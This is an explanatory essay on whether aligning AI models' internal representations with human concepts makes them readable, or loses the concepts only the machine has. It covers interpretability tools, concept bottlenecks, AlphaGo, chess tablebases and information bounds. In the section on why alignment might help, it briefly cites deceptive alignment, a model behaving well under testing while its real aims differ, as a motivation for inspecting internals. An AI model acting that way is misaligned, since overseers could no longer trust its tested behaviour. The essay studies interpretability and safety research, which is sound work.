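# Whether human-aligned representations limit interpretability to concepts people already have

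## Human-like representations as a way to understand AI models

Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, learn from examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a network has learned by looking inside it.

One proposal for making AI models easier to understand is to train or adjust them so that their internal organisation resembles the way people organise concepts. A person who examined such a model would then recognise its concepts and how they are arranged. But a model that is better than people at some task may owe its advantage to concepts that people do not have. Giving it a human-like organisation might remove those concepts, or leave them somewhere nobody can read.

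### Representations, concepts and the tools that read them

When a network processes a picture, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the picture at that layer. A list of 768 numbers can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where the distance between two points indicates how similarly the network represents two pictures. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes vision models that place pictures of two sheep close together and a picture of a sheep far from one of a cake.

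A concept is harder to define. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) define it as "a unit of knowledge" that helps to solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. In their example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds.

Inside a network, researchers usually model a concept as a direction. The classic case, which *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) recounts, comes from early language models that gave each word a list of numbers. Subtract the list for "woman" from the list for "man", and the result is roughly the list for "king" minus the list for "queen". The same step through the space takes you from female to male in both pairs, so that step can stand for the concept. The general form of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis, on which a representation x is approximately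 a weighted sum of a few concept directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that represents a concept, and each f is a number for how strongly that concept is present. There are many more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains that some interference between them is therefore unavoidable.

The hypothesis that models represent concepts as single directions is useful but probably incomplete. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, concepts such as age, temperature and colour form smooth curved shapes instead. Schut and colleagues call linearity a strong assumption that may make them miss some concepts, but they adopt it because it has worked surprisingly often.

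A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a chosen concept is present. To build one for beaks, a researcher collects activations for pictures with and without beaks, fits a linear boundary that separates the two groups, and tests it on new pictures. If the boundary also separates the new pictures, the activations contain information about beaks. A probe can only detect a concept that somebody has already thought of.

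A sparse autoencoder can find features in a model without being given the concepts in advance. It is a small second network trained to rebuild each of the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained one for each of six vision models. For five of the six, it rebuilt an activation of 768 numbers from 38 features out of a dictionary of 7,680. The rebuilt activation is never exact, so the dictionary always misses a little of what the model computes. The features also have no names. According to *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), the common way to label one is to collect the passages of text that activate it most and have a language model write a short description of what they share. If the feature matched no concept that people have, this step would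 produce a vague or wrong label.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a further weakness of both tools. A probe shows that information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it. A sparse feature can help reconstruct an activation without being a causal part of the computation. Changing the model itself is appealing largely because the model was not trained to be readable through either tool.

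### Measuring how human-like a model is

Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton define representational alignment in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) as the degree to which a model's representations match those of people for the same inputs. They call a model that scores well "human-aligned", a term that does not directly concern good behaviour. They give the example of an alchemist and a chemist, who lack representational alignment because they categorize the world differently, regardless of their morals.

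Researchers can't observe a person's representations directly, so they infer them from similarity judgments. In the standard test, the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. The choice implies that the other two are closer to each other in that person's mind than either is to the one picked.

Take a trial from Lampinen and Greff with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish. To get a model's answer, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, take the representations of the three pictures and compute the cosine similarity of each pair, a number that reaches 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Suppose the results are these (the figures are invented, the outcome is not):

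| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| fox and starfish | 0.6 |
| fox and cat | 0.5 |
| starfish and cat | 0.3 |

The fox and the starfish are the closest pair, so the cat is the odd one out. Most vision models give this answer, and Lampinen and Greff attribute it to superficial features such as background colour and texture. The model scores zero on this trial. Its alignment score is the share of trials on which its answer matches the human one.

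The trials come mostly from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, with 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people. Guessing would score about 33%. The highest achievable score is about 67%, because people disagree on some trials. They easily pick the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not from a knife, a table and a candelabra. Making a model bigger does little for its score, so making it human-aligned requires a more specific change.

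Every object in THINGS is concrete and has an ordinary English name. A high score therefore shows that a model arranges familiar objects much as people do, but it doesn't measure whatever else the model may represent.

### Three ways to make a model more human-like

The lightest method leaves the model alone and reshapes its output. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, freeze a vision model and fit a transformation x′ = Wx + b on top of it, where W is a matrix and b a list of offsets. The fit works on probabilities. For the fox trial, the probability that fox and cat are the closest pair is

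exp(0.5) / (exp(0.6) + exp(0.5) + exp(0.3)) ≈ 0.34

and the procedure adjusts W and b to push up the probability of whichever pair people chose, over the whole set of human answers. Done naively, this scrambles the fine detail. THINGS trials mostly turn on broad categories, so nothing in the fit protects the difference between two breeds of dog, and only 12% of test images kept the same nearest neighbour. The remedy was a second term in the objective that penalises changes to each picture's neighbourhood, with a dial that sets how much human structure to trade for how much of the original.

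This method changes the final representation but none of the layers that produced it, so if the model had an odd way of distinguishing foxes from starfish, it still has it.

Fine-tuning goes deeper, because it changes the model's own weights. But THINGS has millions of answers about only a few thousand images, and a powerful model that trains on them directly overfits and forgets many of its earlier skills. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, avoided this with AligNet, a method that uses a model as a stand-in for people. They fitted a transformation of the kind just described onto one strong vision model, the "teacher". They then used the teacher to sort a large image collection into broad clusters, drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how similar each pair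 was in the teacher's representation. Other models, the "students", trained on these synthetic judgments until their own similarities matched. The training objective also includes a penalty on how far a student's weights move from where they started. Fine-tuning therefore also involves a trade-off, since a weaker penalty lets the student move closer to human structure but overwrite more of what it had learned before.

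A third approach builds human concepts into the architecture. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to predict ten clinical concepts from a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A second stage then uses only those ten values to predict how severe a radiologist would grade the arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that value, and the predicted grade updates.

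That strictness is a problem if the list of concepts is incomplete. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that such a bottleneck may discard information that the task needs but the list lacks. Some designers therefore add a side channel for everything without a name. Madsen and colleagues' language model, Steerling-8B, has a library of more than 33,000 human-readable concepts and an "unknown" part for what the library misses. Adding such a channel implies that the named concepts do not cover everything the model needs.

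### Why anyone expects this to help

If a model works through the same concepts as its user, such as a radiologist, the user can read its reasons, correct any that are wrong, and has grounds for trusting the result when the reasons look right. Shared concepts are even more attractive for safety, because testing behaviour from outside has limits. Barez and colleagues argue that the standard behavioural methods are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while its real aims differ. Inspecting the model's internal representations might reveal the deception, provided that people can understand them.

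Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, credit human-like representations with better generalisation, robustness, interpretability and value alignment (a model's conformity to human values). They hold that value alignment requires representational alignment. In their data, though, closer alignment with people did not always go with better learning. Across 491 vision models, those that learned a new category best from a single example were either highly aligned with people or highly misaligned, and those in between did worst.

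The claim about values rests partly on a small simulation in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024). An agent chose among 100 actions, each with a morality score between −3 and 3, and learned from rewards based on those scores. It also received a table of how similar the actions were. When the researchers corrupted the table, the agent took more immoral actions and needed longer to learn. But they had computed the table from the morality scores, so the correct version already gave the agent much of the information it was supposed to learn. The result is therefore weak evidence that real systems need human-like representations to be good.

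*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), by Sucholutsky, Griffiths and many colleagues, takes a more cautious position. In its account, similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar outputs, though the two tend to influence each other. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim, and it seems the safer position to adopt.

There is more direct evidence on readability. Colin and colleagues showed 377 people examples of what activates a given feature in a vision model, then asked them to click where the same feature would appear in a new picture. People did better with models whose broad similarity judgments matched the human ones in THINGS (a rank correlation of 0.84). Agreement on fine distinctions, such as which of two butterflies is more like a third, did not significantly predict how well people did. The study compared only six models and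 did not intervene on any of them, so it cannot establish that raising a model's alignment would make it easier to read, but the result is what we would expect if it did.

Andrew Lampinen, one of the researchers on AligNet, goes further in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, calling the adjusted representations "more human-like, and therefore more interpretable". That inference is plausible for concepts people already have, such as foxes and starfish, but less obvious when a model has learned something with no human counterpart.

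### Two overlapping circles

Most of this debate uses a diagram by Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. One circle, H, holds the concepts people have, and another, M, holds the concepts a machine has. A person and a machine can most easily understand each other where the circles overlap (M∩H). H−M holds the concepts only people have, and M−H holds those only the machine has.

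The usual example of M−H is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. Schut and colleagues, including Kim, complain that interpretability research has mostly tried to "shoehorn" M into its overlap with H. They searched M−H instead, using the chess program AlphaZero.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even concepts that seem to belong in the drawing's overlap will differ between people and models on close inspection. Their example is a single unit in an OpenAI network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which researchers named the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new word, as a reminder that it only partly matches what people mean by sentiment.

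Each method of making a model human-like draws its material from H, such as people's odd-one-out answers or a radiologist's list of concepts. None of these methods has any human examples of M−H to work from. What happens, then, to knowledge in the model that no person has when engineers make the model human-like?

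## What makes a concept superhuman

Whether human-aligned representations limit interpretability to concepts people already have depends on what superhuman knowledge consists of. A machine can outperform people at a task without having any concept they lack, and people could quickly learn some of the concepts they do lack.

### Where superhuman ability comes from

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of their chess study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with knowledge people already have, and knowledge people don't have. They treat the last two as superhuman knowledge and set raw computing power aside.

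A machine can have superhuman ability without superhuman concepts, as early chess programs show. Programmers wrote human chess knowledge into them, and the programs became stronger than people by examining far more variations than any person could. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A grandmaster could have read the rules it used to score a position and agreed with most of them. A machine like this loses nothing by working through human concepts.

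New reasoning and new knowledge are harder to tell apart. For example, anyone who knows what a piece and an attack are in chess can define a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once. The fork is still a concept in its own right, because players who know it see chances that others miss. Most concepts combine older ones in this way, so it seems reasonable to count a new, reusable combination as something people lacked.

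A superhuman concept must therefore lie in M−H and help the machine do better than people. A machine may have many concepts in M−H that don't help it do this.

H also has to be defined as of a particular date. Schut and colleagues estimate it for chess from grandmasters' games, which record what strong players have done so far. A concept missing from those games may still be easy for a grandmaster to learn.

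### Undiscovered, unwieldy and ungraspable concepts

It helps to have names for the different ways in which people can lack a concept.

An *undiscovered* concept is one that nobody has yet but that a person could learn once somebody pointed it out.

An *unwieldy* concept can be fully described in words people already use, but the description is too long to reason with. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* imagines a present-day physicist arriving in the year 500 with some electronics. The physicist could explain every step of how the electronics work, but the explanation would take years. Teaching and naming the intermediate ideas one at a time would eventually make it short.

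A concept is *ungraspable* if no sequence of intermediate ideas would make it small enough for a person to hold in mind.

The worry that human-aligned representations reduce a model's capability applies to any concept people haven't discovered, including those they could easily learn. A network that grades arthritis from ten clinical signs would miss an eleventh that no radiologist had noticed, even if radiologists could learn to see it in a day.

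An undiscovered concept is unreadable only until someone learns it. Part of a model would stay unreadable only if the model depended on concepts people cannot grasp, or on unwieldy ones that it acquired faster than people could break them down.

The same essay predicts that concepts of visible things, such as dogs and tables, are unlikely to become stranger as AI systems improve, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. It expects theoretical concepts to change more, since people have replaced the physics of the ancient Greeks several times but kept their concept of a dog. It also expects AI systems to invent many specialised concepts, as people did for chess. Most of the evidence on human-aligned models comes from tests on pictures of familiar objects, where superhuman concepts would be rarest if the essay is right.

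### Move 37

In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the side towards the centre. Go players call this a shoulder hit and use it often, but usually on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which gives the opponent more territory along the side in exchange for influence over the middle. A contributor to the forum thread *What was so great about move 37* says that Michael Redmond, a professional commentating live, put the stone on his display board and then moved it because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly.

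In a statement that History of Information reproduces, the AlphaGo team put the chance of a human playing move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol at 1 in 10,000. But the team gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him his only victory. So a move isn't superhuman just because humans would rarely play it.

KataGo is a Go program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. Programs of this type have a network that proposes moves and a search that checks them by playing them out. KataGo's main developer comments in the thread that a recent KataGo network, without any search, gives move 37 a probability of about 25%. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. The result without search suggests that a network can store whatever makes the move attractive, but it doesn't settle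 how much AlphaGo itself relied on search.

The developer also considers the move less remarkable than its reputation suggests. According to stronger programs, it has little effect on who is winning, and other moves are about as good. The variations that follow are simple enough for a professional to read. In 2016, professionals lacked the sense that the resulting shapes would be useful fifty or a hundred moves later.

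Hewitt and colleagues write that the general concept behind the move is "yet to be understood". The developer doubts that anyone could usefully explain it in words, because it amounts to a feeling for which positions are better, but allows that today's professionals may have a different feeling from practising with the programs. People could then learn the concept even if they couldn't describe it. The developer also places the programs' judgement on a continuum with that of top professionals, whose moves can surprise strong amateurs in much the same way.

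Other AlphaGo moves are easier to classify. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Hui, 2017) describes an early invasion of the corner at the point on the third line from both edges. Players had long avoided it in the opening because the textbook sequence gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the textbook exchanges, taking the territory while conceding only moderate influence. The idea can be explained in a few sentences of ordinary Go vocabulary, and by April 2017 at least one professional had tried it in an official game. AlphaGo's version was an undiscovered concept that moved from M−H into the overlap in about a year.

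### Endgame databases

Chess endgames seem to be a harder case. An endgame database covers every position with a given small number of pieces and records who wins with perfect play, and in how many moves. A program builds it by working backwards from all the positions where one side is checkmated. It finds the positions from which a player can reach one of those in a single move, then the positions where the opponent cannot avoid that, and so on until it finds no more. The remaining positions are draws.

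The longest forced wins go far beyond anything a person could calculate. The figures in ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) run as follows:

| Pieces on the board | Longest forced win found |
|---|---|
| 4 | just over 30 moves |
| 5 | 115 moves |
| 6 | 262 moves |
| 7 | 549 moves |
| 8 | 584 moves |

The physicist Marc Bourzutschky found the 584-move win, in which a rook, two bishops and a pawn beat a queen and a pawn. That total includes only the moves up to checkmate or a won ending with seven pieces, while the others include every move to mate. Longer wins may well exist. The eight-piece tables that Lichess' *Op1* announced in 2025 fill 63 tebibytes and cover only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, and Lichess says the full set is "not on the horizon".

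The table is not a concept under the definition Schut and colleagues use. It solves the task, but it is far from concise and doesn't help with positions it doesn't list. The only reason it provides for move 300 is that every alternative takes longer or fails to win.

The length of a win is a poor guide to whether some concept could summarise the table. The 115-move record belongs to the ending of two knights against a pawn, which the theoretician Troitsky had analysed by hand long before computers could solve it. ChessBase notes that databases later confirmed much of his work. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson challenged the American grandmaster Walter Browne to win with a queen against a database defending with a rook. Browne failed to win within fifty moves, but after studying the ending he won on the fiftieth move of his second attempt.

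Some of the strangeness also comes from how the program counts. In a note to the record win, which a contributor posted in the forum thread *How is work on 8-man tablebases progressing?*, Bourzutschky warns that moves near the end may look odd because of the rule for choosing between ways of losing material. More generally, the fastest win exploits incidental details of the position, whereas a slower win might follow a plan that a person could learn.

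Nobody has found such a plan for the 584-move ending. If a network much smaller than the table played the ending perfectly, that would be good evidence of some regularity to learn, since the network would be too small to memorise the answers. Without that evidence, the win may have no explanation shorter than the calculation. People can check that the calculation is correct, and there may be nothing more to understand. This differs from a concept that a machine has but people cannot grasp.

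### Image patterns that mean nothing to people

Someone who knows a picture-classifying network can change a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network will call a dog a cat. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many of them exploit patterns that really do predict the label, though for years many had regarded them as plain errors.

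"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines non-robust features for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1 and f(x) is the value of a feature on picture x. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an opponent makes the worst small change to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

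"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment showing that networks can classify pictures using features people don't notice. Each picture in a standard ten-class training set was altered until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat", so the labels looked random to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, unaltered pictures correctly 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, all the pictures from a class received the same wrong label, so the features a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 44%.

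Later work narrowed the claim. In a reply in the journal *Distill* the same year, Gabriel Goh found that some of the 63% came from ordinary visible features that had leaked in with the alterations, but very little of the 44% did. In the same discussion, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled a network but from which a new network learned nothing, so some adversarial examples are just errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the non-robust patterns were of little use to models that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. They concluded that the patterns are closer to shortcuts specific to one type of training.

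Hewitt and colleagues cite adversarial examples as a reason to expect that the gap between people and machines will not close. The patterns these examples exploit do seem to belong to M−H, but they are poor examples of superhuman concepts. People recognise dogs without them, and a network that depends on them is easier to fool. Removing them to make a model more human-like might reduce its benchmark accuracy without losing any insight into dogs.

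### Whether existing words are enough

Some people doubt that M−H poses a special problem of understanding. Hewitt and colleagues describe this view before arguing against it. People often extend their knowledge without coining a word, by combining things they already know into a longer description. If that always works, interpretability only needs a way to translate machine concepts into ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues attribute to this side the slogan "We can't understand what we can't describe."

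It is trivially true that a neural network's concepts can always be described. Anyone with the model can write down every number in it and every step of the arithmetic, which gives a complete account of its concepts. Hewitt and colleagues observe that researchers already have this account and do not regard it as understanding.

They therefore grant in their reply that some description may be possible, but dispute its usefulness. Without a word for "house", they say, people would have to describe one each time. Conversation would become very slow, and it would be hard to build further ideas such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". A short name lets people treat a long description as one piece and combine it with others. This is a strong point about unwieldy concepts, because their descriptions leave a person no room to think about anything else. They propose that people and machines should share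 new words.

Schut and colleagues give another reason to distrust descriptions in familiar terms. Because words keep their existing meanings, a description of a new concept will always make it sound like something already known. They found it hard to label AlphaZero's chess concepts without oversimplifying. Their rough label for one concept, "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", uses only familiar words and would not help a player find the move.

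Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a name alone has the same shortcoming, because being able to refer to a concept is different from knowing what it means. Somebody still has to learn the concept, and move 37 suggests that people may do this through practice, with little help from words. The slogan is therefore too strong for skills. It is more convincing for someone who needs to check a machine's reasons, since a professional whose intuition about a position has come to match a program's evaluation still can't say why the move is right.

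### Whether human understanding has fixed limits

Ungraspable concepts are possible only if there are things that people couldn't understand with any amount of teaching. Philosophers were arguing about whether such things exist well before anyone applied the question to AI.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it a grasp of that property. Monkeys may grasp properties that rats cannot, and humans may grasp some that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason to think that human minds are free of such limits, and a property we cannot grasp could still be real.

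McGinn's own example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Introspection acquaints us with consciousness but not with the brain, which we perceive only as an object in space. McGinn argues that theories built to explain what we perceive will introduce only more properties of objects in space, so we can't form the concept that would connect consciousness to the brain. But physics has arrived at quantities, such as the quantum state, that resemble nothing anyone has perceived. If theory can reach that far from observation, McGinn needs a further reason why it can't reach the property he has in mind.

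The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he describes people as "universal explainers". Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and he holds that the brain is already general in this sense. People can make up for limits in speed or memory with aids such as pencil and paper. Deutsch argues that claiming some truths are beyond us in kind, whatever aids we use, amounts to saying the world has no explanation, which he equates with belief in the supernatural. He also rejects the comparison with rats, because he thinks the ability to explain is general once a species has it at all.

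The argument is weakest in assuming that people can understand whatever they can compute. A person with enough paper could do all the arithmetic of a Go network by hand, arrive at the same moves, and learn nothing about Go. Deutsch could reply that an explanation of the moves exists and the person hasn't found it yet, but the endgame databases make it uncertain that such an explanation always exists.

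Deutsch's claim is about what people could come to understand with unlimited time and the right tools. Even if he is right, unwieldy concepts are a practical problem for an engineer who has to decide this week whether to trust a model. If McGinn is right that some things are closed to us, it doesn't follow that any existing machine has a concept of them. Failing to explain a machine's concept wouldn't show whether Deutsch or McGinn is right, because people who haven't grasped a concept can't tell whether it is closed to them or merely difficult. If someone does learn the concept, that shows people can understand it.

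## The argument that human alignment sets a limit

Whether or not people could in time learn every concept a machine has, engineers can only align a model with the concepts people have now. The objection to doing so runs like this:

1. In some domain, a model does better than people because it uses concepts in M−H, the ones only the machine has.
2. Aligning the model moves its representation towards H, the concepts people have.
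3. So each M−H concept the model relied on is afterwards either gone or still there, in some part of the representation that alignment did not reach.
4. If it is gone, the model loses whatever performance depended on it.
5. If it is still there, people can't read it, because alignment made only the other part readable.

It follows that no human-aligned model can be both better than people in that domain and fully readable.

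The claim about superhuman performance is true only in some domains. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with concepts that grandmasters shared, so the argument doesn't apply to it. AlphaZero is a more likely case, but Schut and colleagues conjecture that much of its difference from human play lies in how it connects positions to concepts. People have habits about which concepts matter in a position, and AlphaZero learned without those habits. Its advantage might then consist largely of new links among familiar concepts, which a human-aligned representation may be able to represent.

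Moving a model towards human concepts (H) also does not necessarily move it away from concepts that only the machine has (M−H). A chess program could learn what grandmasters mean by a bad bishop without forgetting anything else. Training on human similarity judgments affects how a model arranges things like sheep and cakes, but does not require it to discard what people never mention. It could still lose some of its own concepts, because a network has limited capacity and training for one thing can overwrite another. That risk depends on the training method.

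As for what people can't read, the argument only shows that alignment won't make it readable. People may still learn it by other means.

### Two separate limits

The capability limit is how well a model can perform when it must work through human concepts. The interpretability limit is how much of a model people can understand when they can read only the human concepts in it. Either limit can apply without the other.

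The network that grades arthritis from ten clinical signs misses whatever the signs leave out, but a radiologist can read everything the grade is based on. Using only those signs therefore limits the network's capability but not its interpretability. Adding a side channel that bypasses the signs can make the network as accurate as an unrestricted one, but the radiologist who reads the ten signs then no longer knows everything that went into the grade.

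A model can also avoid both limits if human concepts are enough for the task. Koh and colleagues found that their networks made about as many errors as ordinary ones. But the right answer in their x-ray task was the grade a radiologist would give, so a concept that no radiologist has would be unlikely to help much. Their result is good evidence that human concepts can reproduce human judgment, but we can't infer much from it about tasks where machines do better than people.

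### The limits in terms of information

The mutual information between two quantities is the average amount by which learning one reduces your uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options. If a chess puzzle has four candidate moves, each equally likely to be the best, finding the best one takes two bits. Advice that always rules out two of the four provides one bit.

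Write X for the input (here the chess position), Y for the right answer (the best move), A for the aligned part of the model's representation and R for the remainder. I(Y; A) is the mutual information between the best move and the aligned part. If the model's output depends on the position only through A, then

I(Y; output) ≤ I(Y; A)

because no calculation on A can bring back something about the position that A left out. This is the capability limit. If the output can also draw on the remainder, the information available to it is

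I(Y; A, R) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; R | A)

The last term, I(Y; R | A), is what R adds about the best move for somebody who already knows A. In the puzzle, suppose the human concepts always narrow four moves to two, and the remainder always picks the right one of those two. Each term is then one bit. A person reading the model can see how it narrows the choice to two moves but not why it picks one over the other. Interpretability is limited because the last term, the useful knowledge that people cannot read, is greater than zero.

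The same notation gives the condition under which human concepts cost nothing. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes it as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

where C is the list of human concepts. Once you know which concepts are present, looking at the input again tells you almost nothing more about the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks real lists seldom meet this condition, partly because it is hard to foresee every concept that a later task will need. A list without "scales", for example, gives a classifier no good way to recognise reptiles.

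These formulas don't account for how hard anything is to work out, which matters a great deal in chess. Everybody can see where the pieces stand, and that alone determines which moves are best. If A contained the whole position in ordinary terms, such as "white rook on a1", I(Y; A) would already be as large as it could be and the remainder would add nothing. A grandmaster and AlphaZero looking at the same board have the same information but differ in what they can work out from it. So the bound only matters when A is a summary that records things like whose king is safer and leaves out where each piece stands.

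*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives a small example of the same thing, in which the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts contain all the information needed, but a final step that only adds up weighted concepts can't solve the task, because if each concept alone makes the total high enough for a "yes", both together make it higher still. With a side channel, the model can learn "the first without the second" and "the second without the first" as extra numbers, and a weighted sum then works. The side channel adds no information beyond the concepts, so I(Y; R | A) is zero, and anyone could understand it once it was explained.

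A model that does badly using only human concepts may therefore just have too simple a final step. A more powerful final step, such as a neural network, fixes that, but while people can still see which concepts went in, they can't follow how the network combined them. A model can therefore be hard to understand even if it has no concepts of its own.

### A hundred chess positions

As an invented example, suppose 100 chess positions each have one best move. A model that works only through human concepts finds the best move in 70 of them. A model that also has a remainder outside those concepts finds it in 95, including all 70. Chess players then learn one of the second model's concepts, which is enough to solve 10 of the 25 positions that only that model solved.

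| Model | Best move found | Human concepts are enough | Needs the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human concepts only | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| With a remainder | 95 | 70 | 25 |
| Human concepts only, after people learn the new concept | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| With a remainder, after people learn the new concept | 95 | 80 | 15 |

People can read all of the model restricted to human concepts, but it solves 25 fewer positions than the model with a remainder, which loses no performance. Those 25 extra positions are the ones people can't explain.

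After people learn the new concept, the restricted model improves from 70 to 80 only if engineers rebuild it to include the concept. The model with a remainder plays exactly as before, but people can now explain 80 of its moves. Both limits therefore depend on what people know at the time and loosen as H grows.

Counts of correct moves don't convert into bits at a fixed rate. Say each position offers two candidate moves, equally likely to be best, so that one bit settles it. The restricted model might be certain in 40 positions and guess in the other 60, which gives 70 right answers and an average of 0.4 bits per position. Or it might be 70% sure in every position. That also gives 70 right answers, but only

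1 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.12 bits

per position. A measured drop in accuracy shows that a limit exists, but it doesn't show how much knowledge is missing.

The table may also overstate how much people can read, because it assumes that when human concepts are enough to find a move, the model used them to find it. A model with a remainder doesn't have to work that way. Debot and Marra measure reliance on a side channel by replacing its contents with something that doesn't depend on the input and counting how often the answer stays the same. In the example, the count would be between 70 and 75, because the original and altered versions agree on the 70 positions they both solve and might agree on some or all of the five they both miss. When Debot and Marra trained models for accuracy alone, the models relied heavily on the side channel even in a task where the concepts were enough.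 Penalizing every disagreement between the two versions during training stopped this, provided the final step was powerful enough to do without the side channel. Even a perfect score would prove only that the model could reach the same answers through the concepts, not that it ordinarily does.

Espinosa Zarlenga is less troubled by remainders, arguing that a partial explanation is still useful and that a model without a remainder explains no more and makes more mistakes. In a bird-identification task with 22 named concepts, a network restricted to them was right 47.6% of the time, and one with 500 extra unnamed units was right 73.3% of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five units that contributed most to each network's answer for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two restricted networks share when they start training from different random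 numbers. The larger network seems to use the named concepts in much the same way as the restricted one.

That defence of the larger network is fair on average, but a user usually has one prediction to judge. The user can't tell from the five heaviest units whether the named concepts were enough to identify a particular bird or whether the network needed the other 500 units. Together, those 500 units raised accuracy by nearly 26 percentage points.

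### How the premises fare under each method

The argument applies best to a layer of named concepts. By design, such a layer loses any M−H concept left off the list, so the capability limit applies in full. In practice, the layer may let other information through. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training requires the unit for a concept to predict that concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. For example, the unit for bone spurs might give 0.91 for one x-ray and 0.97 for another. Both values mean "yes", but training can use the difference between them to carry information about the cartilage. In the extreme, a single unit could encode the whole x-ray and still meet the requirement.

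A true bottleneck needs a stricter condition:

I(Z; X | C) = 0

where Z is the unit and C its concept. Once you know whether there are bone spurs, the unit must tell you nothing more about the x-ray. Almudévar and colleagues get close to this by training a second small predictor to guess the unit's value from the concept alone, and penalising the unit for any difference. A cruder remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no". Without some such measure, the model avoids part of the capability limit by taking on the interpretability limit. What makes this worse than an open side channel is that the extra information travels under the label "bone spurs", so a radiologist has no reason to suspect it.

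An invertible transformation behaves in the opposite way. If W has an inverse, anyone can exactly undo the x′ = Wx + b that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted:

x = W⁻¹(x′ − b)

The new representation then contains just as much information as the old one, so no M−H concept can disappear, but a concept may become much harder to use. Suppose W leaves one direction alone and multiplies another by 0.01. Two dogs that were 1 apart in the second direction are now 0.01 apart. A classifier that multiplied that direction by 100 would recover the difference, but the difference will have little effect on a classifier that compares distances or learns from a few examples. So the naive fit to human judgments, which made the models worse at learning from a few examples, could have done so without destroying any information.

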